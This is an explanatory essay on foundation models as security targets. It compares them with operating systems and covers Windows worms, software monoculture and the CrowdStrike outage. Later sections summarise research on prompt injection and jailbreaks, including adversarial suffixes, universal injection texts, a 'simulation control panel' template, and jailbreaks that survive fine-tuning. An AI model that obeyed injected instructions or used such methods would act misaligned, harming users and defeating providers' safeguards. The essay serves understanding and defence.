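# Foundation models as targets for attackers: the comparison with operating systems, the attacks and the defences

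## What does it mean to say that a foundation model is like an operating system?

A foundation model is a large AI model that one organisation trains on a broad mass of data and that many others use as the base of their own products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a survey by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself but supports everything that people build on it. In the survey's section on security, Florian Tramèr, Rohith Kuditipudi and Xuechen Li compared a foundation model with an operating system, the software (such as Windows, Linux or Android) that runs every other program on a computer. If the comparison is right, an attacker who breaks a popular model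 has a way into many products at once, and a company that secures the model helps to protect all of them.

Training consists mostly of prediction. The developer hides a word in a text or cuts a sentence short, and the model predicts what is missing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of every connection in its network, to make later predictions slightly better. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the developer can use an enormous amount of it. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model of its time, had 175 billion weights. In a second round, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The weights store the result of both rounds, so anyone who copies them has the model.

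The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so most companies adapt an existing model. They can fine-tune it, by training it further on examples from their own field; prompt it, by writing standing instructions in plain language that go in front of whatever the user types; or connect it to other software, so that it can look things up and take actions. Some providers publish the weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. The finished application is distinct from the model inside it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. By early 2026, at least 700 million people a week were using the leading systems.

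### An office assistant, layer by layer

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's e-mail and files. According to Microsoft, when an employee asks a question, such as what a supplier has written about a delivery date, the software searches the e-mails, chats and documents that the employee has permission to open and adds what it finds to the question. It sends this longer prompt to the model, displays the model's answer, and saves the exchange in the employee's chat history. The prompt can also include web pages and attached files. An assistant that could also send messages and edit files would be an agent, which is an application in which the model takes actions.

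Between the weights and the employee lie several platform layers, with different owners.

| Layer | In the office assistant | Who controls it | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that turn a prompt into an answer | The provider, or anyone with a downloaded copy | Every application on that model |
| Provider's service | The servers that run the model, and the filters around it | The provider | Every customer of the service |
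| System instructions | Standing text on how to behave in this job | The assistant's maker | Every user of the assistant |
| Memory | Earlier chats and saved notes | The assistant's software and the employee | One employee |
| Tools | Functions that search the mailbox, open a file or send a message | The assistant's maker and the company's administrators | Every user of the assistant |
| Connected accounts | The mailbox and file store, with the employee's own permissions | The employee and the employer | One employee, sometimes a team |

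Most of these layers meet in the context window, the single stream of text that the model reads at once. It contains the system instructions, the employee's question, the old chats and the supplier's e-mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. A stranger who can get text into the data can therefore try to pass it off as an instruction.

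### What an operating system does

An operating system shares one machine among many programs. It decides which program runs when, gives each its portion of memory, and controls their access to the disk, the network and the keyboard. To read a file from the disk, a word processor has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the user account running the word processor may read the file, then returns the contents or refuses.

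*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a classic tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a *principal* as an entity to which a system grants authorisations, such as a user. It defines a *permission* as one particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file differs from permission to change it. The processor helps enforce the kernel's decisions through levels of privilege called rings. The kernel runs in ring 0, the most privileged, and ordinary programs run in less privileged rings, where the hardware blocks them from accessing most of the machine directly. This design assumes that any running program may be hostile.

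### The claim of 2021

Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li predicted that the security role of foundation models "will be akin to" that of the operating system in traditional software. They based this on the models' generality and ubiquity.

They warned that a foundation model may become a single point of failure, a component whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. Someone who poisons the training data with malicious examples might affect every application adapted from the model. An input that fools the model might fool the applications too. If the model has memorised private documents, each product built on it could leak them. The provider may also become a single point of trust. Customers of GPT-3, for example, had to upload any data they used to fine-tune or query the model to OpenAI's servers, even if it was sensitive. The three authors could cite only a handful of experiments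 on poisoning and on the transfer of attacks, mostly with models such as GPT-2 and CLIP, a system that matches images with text.

The same argument also gives reason for hope, because a model can be a *choke point*, one place where a good defence protects every application built on it. Applications can inherit strengths as well as weaknesses, and the paper cited research in which a model that resisted adversarial inputs kept that resistance after adaptation to new tasks. A provider that could "(somehow)" fend off poisoning, theft and overload could then offer that protection to its customers. The "somehow" was warranted, because the paper acknowledged in the same section that the great size of current models had brought little gain in resistance to worst-case attacks.

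They saw the same trade-off in database systems and web browsers. Each is an abstraction layer, software that hides the details below it so that the programs above need not deal with them. A bank and a newspaper can both publish pages without knowing what computer the reader owns, because the browser handles the differences between computers. Such a layer is a prime target because it serves so many applications, but it can usually also draw on far greater resources for security than any single application could.

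An example with invented numbers shows the strength of this argument and its assumptions. Suppose a thousand firms each spend $10,000 a year defending an application, and each would lose a sum *L* in a break-in. Let *p*(*c*) be the yearly chance of a break-in when the defender spends *c*. With separate defences, the firms together lose 1,000 × *p*($10,000) × *L* in an average year. If they pool the money to defend one shared layer, they lose 1,000 × *p*($10 million) × *L*. If attackers' effort stays the same, the shared layer is better whenever the extra spending lowers the chance of a break-in at all. But the prize for breaking into it is a thousand times larger, so attackers will spend more too, and a break-in hits all thousand firms at once. The comparison also depends on spending improving security. It clearly does to some extent for browsers, because engineers can find a faulty line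 of code and rewrite it, but whether it does for a model is a separate question.

The paper also cautions that applications built on a secure model might still need security measures of their own, just as a secure operating system does not protect a program's designers against every risk. In the office example, a model that nobody could fool would not protect a payroll folder that the company had left open to all staff.

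*10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) also likens a foundation model to an "operating system" of the AI ecosystem, and calls a security flaw in it a single point of failure for the whole ecosystem. The comparison refers to models that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers, which other programs then use to sort or recognise things. Such a model resembles an operating system in that a lot of other software depends on it, though it doesn't control who may open which file.

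### Dependence, privilege and repair

The comparison combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that many applications depend on a single component. The second is that this component has a lot of privilege, meaning permission to read, change or run things. The third is that a fix to the component protects everyone who relies on it. In ordinary software, for example, fifty programs may share a spelling dictionary that has almost no privilege, while the administrator's account at a small firm has great privilege but no other software built on it.

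Dependence on a few models already looked strong in 2021, when Bommasani and colleagues observed that almost all the best language-processing systems were adapted from them. But applications that share a model don't necessarily share its vulnerabilities, because they can differ in their fine-tuning, instructions and filters, any of which might stop an attack that works on the bare model. Researchers need to test whether the same attack works across products without being rebuilt for each one. If it does, attackers would have the same kind of reason to concentrate on the leading models that virus writers long had to concentrate on Windows.

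Privilege is the least settled part of the comparison. The 2021 argument did not need it, since most models then took in text or images and returned text or numbers. An operating system's kernel can reach everything on the machine and decides what every other program may reach. The model in the office assistant has some of this reach, because its output can send an e-mail in the employee's name, but it has no dependable way to control what others may reach. The table of layers shows another difference. In an operating system, every application shares the kernel, which also holds the permissions. With a foundation model, every application shares the weights, which carry no permissions, while the permissions are in the connected accounts, which belong to one person or one team.

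Researchers have matched the parts of an operating system to AI systems in different ways. In *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023), Ge and colleagues made the language model the kernel, with the context window as main memory and tools as peripherals. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues instead treated the model as the untrusted user. Their kernel is the agent runtime, the ordinary software that takes the model's output and carries out the actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that the model should be treated as an operating system treats a process, as something that may misbehave, with the rules enforced outside it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reviews proposals for the model's role and notes that the field has not converged on one layered scheme.

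If the model is the kernel, fooling it means total compromise, so the effort should go into making it very hard to fool. If it is an untrusted program, its owners should expect attackers to fool it now and then, and the protection has to come from whatever checks its requests. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked for such checks by searching today's agent software for counterparts of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections, so by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. These verdicts rest largely on the team's own reading of documentation and code, though when they tested 25 of them on three coding agents, they had to reverse only two. They treated the model as the processor and left it out of the count, so the figures describe the software around the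 model and don't measure how easily the model is fooled.

How a flaw can be repaired depends on who holds the weights. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can change the weights or add a filter overnight, and every application that uses the updated version benefits without installing anything. That is quicker than an operating-system update, which has to reach each machine. A provider that has published its weights cannot recall the copies. A repair also has to survive adaptation of the model, and Vassilev and colleagues list fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals as a kind of attack. Finding the repair may be harder still, because a model's behaviour comes from training and an engineer usually has no faulty line of code to correct.

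### The attacks, by the damage they do

Computer security classifies attacks by which of three properties they damage. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can get the information, *integrity* means that nobody can tamper with the system or make it work against its purpose, and *availability* means that users can use the system when they need it. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li used this scheme, as did Jia and colleagues, who counted six problems of confidentiality in foundation models, three of integrity and one of availability.

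Attacks on confidentiality target the data or the model. In *training-data extraction*, the attacker prompts a model until it reproduces text that it memorised in training. *Membership inference* establishes only whether a particular record was in the training data. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to work out a model's parameters or build an imitation. *Prompt extraction* recovers the hidden system instructions. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 percent of the prompts for certain models and datasets. An intruder on the provider's network could also copy the weights.

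The attacks on integrity are the ones that people usually have in mind when they talk about hacking an AI:

- An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. CLIP, shown an apple with the word "iPod" stuck to it, classified it as an iPod.
- A *jailbreak* is an input by which the user gets a model to break its provider's rules, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play.
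- In a *prompt injection* the attacker is an outsider, who places instructions in material that the model will read. The supplier's e-mail might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the contract file, and the model might obey it against the employee's interest.
- *Data poisoning* means adding harmful examples to the data on which a developer trains a model.
- A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. Poisoning is one way to plant it.

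Jailbreaks don't fit the scheme well, because the user is the attacker and the person harmed may never have used the product. Vassilev and colleagues put them in a separate category, misuse.

Attacks on availability use up resources. The attacker floods the provider with requests, or sends inputs chosen because they take unusually long to process. An outage at the provider stops the office assistant and every other application on the service. Jia and colleagues add that poisoned data could slow down a model's training.

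Several of these names describe a route into the system, and one route can lead to more than one kind of damage. A prompt injection in the supplier's e-mail could make the assistant leak the contract, misreport the delivery date or repeat a search until it runs out of time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or during use. Poisoned training data can affect the weights, which every application on the model shares, whereas an injected e-mail affects only the assistants that read it.

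## Why did attackers concentrate on dominant operating systems, and what limited the damage?

The prediction that a popular model will draw attackers, as a popular operating system did, rests largely on the history of Microsoft Windows. By one estimate, Windows made up 94 percent of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. Around that time, a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anyone having to open a file, spread through Microsoft's software. Two of the best documented, Code Red and Slammer, exploited flaws in server programs that ran on Windows, not in the Windows kernel.

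### Code Red and Slammer

On 19 July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. At its peak, it infected more than 2,000 a minute. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted the victims by monitoring large blocks of internet addresses and recording every computer that tried to contact an unused one. The worm picked its targets at random, so infected computers made many such attempts.

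Code Red exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, the program that sends out a website's pages. Microsoft (2001) traced the flaw to idq.dll, an add-on that let visitors search a site. The add-on copied each incoming web address into a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory, without checking that it fitted. An attacker could cause a buffer overrun by sending an address so long that it spilled into neighbouring memory, with the excess written so that the processor would run it as instructions. The overrun happened before the add-on checked who was asking, so any visitor could trigger it. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, and IIS installed idq.dll, so a server was exposed even if its owner had never set up a search page. The add-on also ran with the privileges of the operating system, so the attacker gained control of the whole machine.

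Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a buffer overrun in SQL Server 2000, Microsoft's database software, and in MSDE 2000, a related database engine included in other Microsoft products. The flaw was in the Resolution Service, which tells programs which network port to use to reach a particular database. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It spread so fast because the entire worm fitted in one 404-byte packet, which an infected machine could send repeatedly without waiting for a reply, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait.

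Luck helped limit the damage. Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight, and its planned flood of traffic against the White House website targeted a fixed numerical address, which made the attack easy to defeat. Slammer did not delete or steal anything, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington, could not use their data-entry terminals. Many administrators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

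### Identical machines fail together

Later in 2003, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the underlying problem was uniformity (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They wrote that the worms "did not have to guess much about the target computers", because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance in antitrust proceedings, but it stressed that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

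Their central argument distinguishes two ways of surviving a failure, keeping spare machines and keeping machines of different kinds. Suppose a company has three servers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same day is 1 in a million. But if all three run software with the same flaw, and a worm that exploits it can reach them all, the chance of losing all three is roughly the chance that the worm arrives. Buying a fourth identical server doesn't lower that chance, because only a server without the flaw would keep running.

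Geer and colleagues thought patching could not keep systems secure. By mid-September 2003 Microsoft had issued 39 patches that year, about one every six days. Ordinary users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install patches without long testing, since repairs often introduced new faults. The group also estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones. That estimate is weak because they did not count any flaws. They derived it from the amount of code and a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code size.

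They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in any critical industry or government body. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its interface specifications so that customers could leave more easily. Many customers stayed because everyone they exchanged documents with used Microsoft Office.

### When does a smaller system become worth attacking?

Uniformity explains why one attack works on so many machines, but attackers also have to choose which system to attack. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would start attacking Apple's Macs, which had long been almost free of malicious software (malware).

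Let *f* be the dominant system's share of all computers, so that the rival's share is 1 − *f*. O'Donnell assumed that every computer is worth the same to a criminal, that users of the dominant system run antivirus software that stops 80 percent of new malware, and that users of the rival run none. Malware for the dominant system then succeeds on 0.2*f* of all computers, and malware for the rival on 1 − *f*. The two are equally profitable when

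0.2*f* = 1 − *f*, which gives *f* = 5/6.

The rival therefore becomes worth attacking once its share passes one sixth, or about 17 percent. Without antivirus software, the threshold would be one half, so in this model the protection on the dominant system makes a small rival attractive to attackers.

The attack came before Macs reached the market share O'Donnell had predicted. In April 2012 the Flashback trojan infected about 700,000 Macs through a flaw in Apple's version of Java. Andy Greenberg, in a *Forbes* article reproduced by MacSurfer, put the Mac's market share at 11 percent. O'Donnell attributed the early attack to antivirus software detecting more than the 80 percent of malware he had assumed, which lowered the threshold. In tests that year even the weakest product detected 93 percent of malware samples. The threshold is (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*), where *d* is the detection rate, so a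 rate of 93 percent gives about 6.5 percent.

The corrected model predicts the attack too early, since the Mac had passed 6.5 percent years before Flashback, whereas the original predicted it too late. O'Donnell acknowledged that the model leaves out the cost of switching targets, which would delay the move. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* that writing malware for another system means learning new skills and buying new tools, and that criminals already had an established ecosystem around Windows. Apple's slowness also mattered, as it took 48 days to pass on a fix that Oracle, the maker of Java, had already released. The model's exact threshold depends heavily on its inputs, so it is best read as showing the direction in which better defences push attackers.

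It also assumes that attackers want as many machines as possible, but someone who wants one particular company's secrets will attack whatever system that company uses. Faster worms can also make smaller groups of machines worth attacking. Attackers had tended to ignore groups of 20,000 or fewer vulnerable machines, because a worm guessing addresses at random rarely hit one of them, but Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a group of that size in under an hour.

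O'Donnell took market share as given. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, let users choose between two platforms while attackers choose which one to target. Platform 1 has share *s* and stops a fraction *p* of attacks, and platform 2 has share 1 − *s* and stops a fraction *q*. An attacker who targets platform 1 gains something only if the user has chosen it, which happens with probability *s*. The gain is then proportional to the platform's size, *s* again, and to its vulnerability, 1 − *p*. In equilibrium both targets have to pay equally well, so

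*s*²(1 − *p*) = (1 − *s*)²(1 − *q*), and therefore *s*/(1 − *s*) = √[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The left-hand side is the leader's share divided by the rival's. A platform with 80 percent of the market has four times its rival's share, so it must be only one-sixteenth as vulnerable. If the rival lets through 16 percent of attacks, the leader can let through only 1 percent. To hold 90 percent of the market, it would have to be 1/81 as vulnerable. Arce concludes that a leading platform has to keep spending more on security just to keep its position.

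The two models disagree about what better security does. In O'Donnell's, a better-defended Windows pushes criminals towards the Mac, while in Arce's, better security attracts users, who then attract more attackers. The disagreement is over whether users leave an insecure platform, and web server data from 2001 offer a small test. In July, the month of Code Red, Microsoft's server ran about 28 percent of active websites, according to The Register's *Netcraft's July 2001 Web Survey* (2001). By September, its share had risen to 30 percent, and MCPmag's *Netcraft* (2001) reported no sign of the mass flight that some had predicted. Two months is a short time, but the figures fit Geer and colleagues' claim that customers were locked in. Arce's equation also gives strange results for real markets. With the 2016 shares Arce cites, about 91 percent for Windows and 7.5 percent for the Mac, Windows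 would be nearly 150 times less vulnerable than the Mac.

### Was uniformity the real problem?

A popular objection to the idea that attackers simply follow market share was that Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server, IIS, rather than Apache, a free rival. In July 2001 Apache ran about 59 percent of all websites and IIS only 26 percent.

Website counts exaggerate the number of Apache machines, because hosting companies often put thousands of Apache sites on a single computer. Netcraft (2001), a British firm that surveys the web, estimated that 49 percent of the computers running public websites used Windows and 28.5 percent used Linux. Apache machines also differed from one another. Murphy (2003), writing on a security mailing list, estimated that there were around a hundred varieties of Apache, built for different operating systems, while IIS ran only on a few closely related versions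 of Windows. An attack on Apache therefore had to fit a particular variety. Netcraft estimated that about 14 million sites were still exposed a week after a serious flaw in Apache came to light in 2002, but the first worm to exploit the flaw worked only against Apache on FreeBSD, one of the many operating systems it ran on. Market share is a rough guide to what matters to an attacker, the number of machines on which one attack works unchanged.

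Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 report, described three weaknesses in its argument in a 2010 essay, *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus software and settings. The Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, so a company may be safer with one system that experts have locked down than with two that less expert staff look after. Third, two systems add very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers traditionally grew, and they give an intruder two sets of flaws to try.

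The security specialist Marcus Ranum had raised the point about settings, and Geer (2004) had already answered it in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* Geer said that machines don't have to be identical, as long as enough of them share a vulnerability. Slammer supports this, since it disrupted airlines and banks by infecting only 75,000 machines, a tiny fraction of all Windows computers. Schneier's point about expertise is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any organisation with a limited security budget.

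Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University tried to keep the advantages of both sides. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued for a monoculture combined with automated diversity. The US Air Force was then planning to standardise its desktop computers, and in October 2007 the two had gathered experts to discuss the risks. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), sorts attacks by the mistake that they exploit:

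- **Configuration attacks** exploit bad settings. A single, carefully checked configuration is a good defence, because experts can get it right once for everyone.
- **Technology attacks** exploit errors in the software, as Code Red and Slammer did. A monoculture makes these worse, because the same error is on every machine.
- **Trust attacks** start from one compromised machine and exploit the trust that its neighbours place in it. Diversity makes these worse, because the intruder can pick whichever machine is weakest.

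Automated diversity addresses the technology attacks by randomly shuffling each computer's internal layout, so that every machine looks the same to its administrator but different to an attacker. The shuffling protects only with some probability, and when it works, the attack usually crashes the computer instead of taking it over. For an air force in combat, a crashed computer may be nearly as bad as a captured one. The workshop lacked data on how common each kind of attack was, so its view that configuration errors were the main weakness was an informed guess.

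### What reduced the harm

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind Code Red a month before the worm struck, and one for Slammer's flaw six months before, but many systems had not installed them. Netcraft (2001) tested IIS sites that used encrypted connections and found that more than 60 percent were vulnerable in June 2001. The share fell significantly after Code Red and after Microsoft released a cumulative patch, which bundled many repairs into one. The timing makes it impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to the easier patch and how much to alarm over the worm. About one in ten of the sites handling online sales and encrypted transactions still had a back door that let outsiders run commands.

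Geer cited data from the security firm Qualys showing that patching follows a half-life curve, with half of the remaining unpatched machines getting the patch in each period of a fixed length. If the half-life were a month, one machine in 64 would still be unpatched after six months, or almost 16,000 out of every million. Automatic updates aim to shorten the half-life by installing patches without waiting for the owner to decide. The worms show how much damage a delay in patching could allow, but the Qualys figures describe patching in general and don't measure how much automatic installation helped.

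**Memory protection.** The buffer overruns of 2001 and 2003 let an attacker place instructions in memory meant for data and have the processor run them. Later systems mark each area of memory as either writable or executable, never both, so the processor will not run what the attacker has just written. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, which requires knowing where those fragments are in memory. Randomising the memory layout hides their locations, and Windows Vista did this for the operating system itself. According to the Air Force workshop, an attack on a randomised program typically failed after two to four instructions.

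Rik Farrow's *Musings* (2012), in the computing magazine *;login:*, was much more pessimistic. Farrow concluded that these defences had done little to limit the amount of malware, based on a presentation of data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from millions of Windows computers. Both findings can be true, because memory protection stops a particular technique from working, while the total amount of malware also depends on how often people install it themselves. Flashback, for example, posed as an update to the Flash video player.

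A sandbox confines a program to a few files and functions, so that an attacker who takes over the program gets little else. The Mac malware Flashback used a bug in Java to escape its sandbox. It could then write to the user's own folders and restart itself at every login, without needing the administrator's password. Farrow thought that Apple's iPhone software was stronger than the Mac's, because it enforced both sandboxing and randomised memory and required signed permission for access to resources. He based this on the design, not on a count of infections.

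The flaw in IIS gave an attacker complete control of the machine. SQL Server ran by default as an ordinary user, so according to Microsoft (2002) the attacker gained the database but not necessarily the operating system. These lower privileges would have restricted a thief, but they made little difference to Slammer's effect on networks, because any program can send ordinary packets without special privileges.

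**Secure development** aims to prevent flaws before software ships, through reviews, automatic checks and tests. The overruns in IIS and SQL Server came from missing length checks, which these methods are meant to catch. Geer and colleagues noticed in 2003 that Microsoft had begun to delay products for security reasons, but thought it too early to tell whether customers would be safer. The benefit is still hard to measure, because a flaw that a reviewer removes before release never causes an outbreak.

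### A crash without an attacker

The American security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can see what every other program does. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine update that crashed millions of Windows machines, according to an estimate in The Hacker News (2024). The crashes affected many organisations, including airlines, banks and hospitals.

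The update contained settings for detecting a new kind of attack, but no new program code. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the program that checked updates before release, which expected 21 input values, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. The mismatch was harmless while the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor did not need to look up the value. The new settings required a real comparison in that field, a case nobody had tested. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, read past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed, and crashed.

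If an ordinary program makes such a mistake, the operating system closes it and the rest keep running. No layer beneath the kernel can do this, so a mistake there stopped Windows altogether. CrowdStrike maintained in its *Tech Analysis* (2024) that an attacker could not have used the error to gain privileges or run code. The damage came entirely from a mistake in a component that was widely shared, highly privileged and quick to update. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

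The incident shows a drawback of automatic updates. They can deliver a fault to every customer within hours, as fast as they deliver a repair, and a cautious owner can't wait a day to see what happens to others. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to work with Microsoft on safer ways for security software to use the kernel, SecurityWeek reported.

Ethan Zuckerman suggested in Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* that society might insist that critical systems be redundant and independent of one another, the same lesson Geer and colleagues had drawn from the worms. Redundancy alone would not have helped an airline that morning, because a spare Windows computer running the same sensor would have received the same file.

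## Does one attack work against every application built on the same model?

A faulty CrowdStrike file crashed millions of Windows machines because they all ran the same security software. Applications built on one foundation model differ more, in their instructions, filters and fine-tuning, so an attack on the model threatens all of them only if it works despite those differences.

Many people depend on a few models, but use varies widely by country. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Their worldwide count of at least 700 million weekly users combines the leading systems, so it doesn't show how many people or products depend on any single model. The way open models are trained shows the dependence more directly. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and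 colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Outside developers have also trained open models from five companies on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In this process, called distillation, one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher).

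### Applications that share one model

Many applications use a model unmodified and differ only in what surrounds it, so an attack that spreads among them has to work despite changes in task and instructions. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested this with simulated e-mail, banking, travel and chat software, where they could check whether the agent had actually sent the message or moved the money. An attacker usually can't know what the user will ask, so they searched for single texts that would work across many tasks. These texts did at least as well as texts built for one task, and they kept working on new tasks and in other kinds of software. Success rates depended on the model. In the best method, one language model wrote injections and revised them after seeing the target's replies. It took over an agent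 running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 45 percent of attempts, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5.

A public contest gives a rough idea of how widely a single attack can work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 simulated jobs, such as sorting e-mail or reviewing code. In most jobs, an attempt counted only if the agent did the harm and gave the user no sign of it. One group of nearly identical texts, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 jobs and on nine models. The attackers could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, which real attackers seldom can, so a template used in real attacks might work against fewer applications.

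An application's own instructions also affect whether an attack works. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks that contestants had written for other models, without changing them, and about 7 percent worked. The test scenario contained two warnings against obeying instructions in outside material. Removing both raised the success rate to 25 percent, while removing only one left it near 7 percent. Two applications on the same model can therefore differ several-fold in their exposure to an old attack because of a few lines of text, though an attacker who knows about the warnings can write a new attack with them in mind.

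Some jailbreaks built on a public model still work after the model is fine-tuned, even though fine-tuning changes its weights. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion weights, on five sets of examples covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics. The attacker had access only to the public original. Between 9 and 40 percent of the jailbreaks built on an original with a standard method also worked on its fine-tuned descendants. Jailbreaks built on an unrelated original did significantly worse.

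Fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses because fine-tuning usually adjusts the original model's weights only slightly. A model turns a prompt, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called internal representations. These hold the features the model has learned, including those that help it recognise a harmful request. Most of this structure survives fine-tuning, so a prompt that gets past the original model's recognition of harm tends to get past the fine-tuned model's too. Tan and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to predict, from the original model's representations alone, whether a jailbreak would also work on a fine-tuned version. From about the fifteenth layer of Llama 2 onwards, its predictions were right roughly three-quarters of the time or more for fine-tuned versions not used in its training.

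They then searched for prompts that the classifier predicted would carry over, and the success rate on the descendants rose to between 63 and 89 percent. The test helped the attacker by letting it study other fine-tuned copies that the same team had made from the same original. Storing the weights at lower precision or confining the fine-tuning to a small add-on made little difference. Further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models more polite and more careful, lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

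Filters that look for unnatural text had no effect, because these jailbreaks read like ordinary language. Secretly changing the original model before fine-tuning it did help. The company reorders the units inside each layer and rescales parts of the network so that the changes cancel out. The model still gives the same answers, but fine-tuning starts from different numbers and ends somewhere else. The attack's success rate fell to between 18 and 31 percent on the four model families that the team tested. Reordering alone should make no difference, since the training algorithm treats all units alike, so the rescaling probably accounts for most of the drop. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the altered weights might be able to work out the secret changes. The experiment also covers only small models, and a company that rents a model through a provider's service can't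 alter the weights in this way.

### From one model to another

The oldest evidence that attacks transfer between language models comes from versions of the same model, GPT-2. In 2019 Wallace, Feng and colleagues showed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that a short meaningless phrase could make GPT-2 produce racist text even when the surrounding text had nothing to do with race. They found the phrase using the smallest version of GPT-2, and it also worked on a larger one.

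Zou, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They added a suffix, a string of odd-looking characters, to a forbidden request. They used a model's weights to calculate which changes to the suffix would make the model more likely to begin its answer with agreement, such as "Sure, here is", and repeated this step many times. Suffixes built on Vicuna, an open model, also worked on ChatGPT and some of its rivals. The researchers suggested that this was partly because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which would make the transfer an early case of a weakness shared through distillation.

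Later models resist these suffixes much better. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), suffixes of this kind succeeded on 98 percent of single tries against GPT-3.5, 13 percent against GPT-4o and 1 percent against Claude Sonnet 4. Prompt injections also transfer poorly to leading models. Hofer and colleagues tuned injections on Qwen3-4B and found that 25 to 36 percent still worked within the Qwen family, but under 2 percent worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attackers therefore gain little against the leading models by tuning attacks on a small open model in this way.

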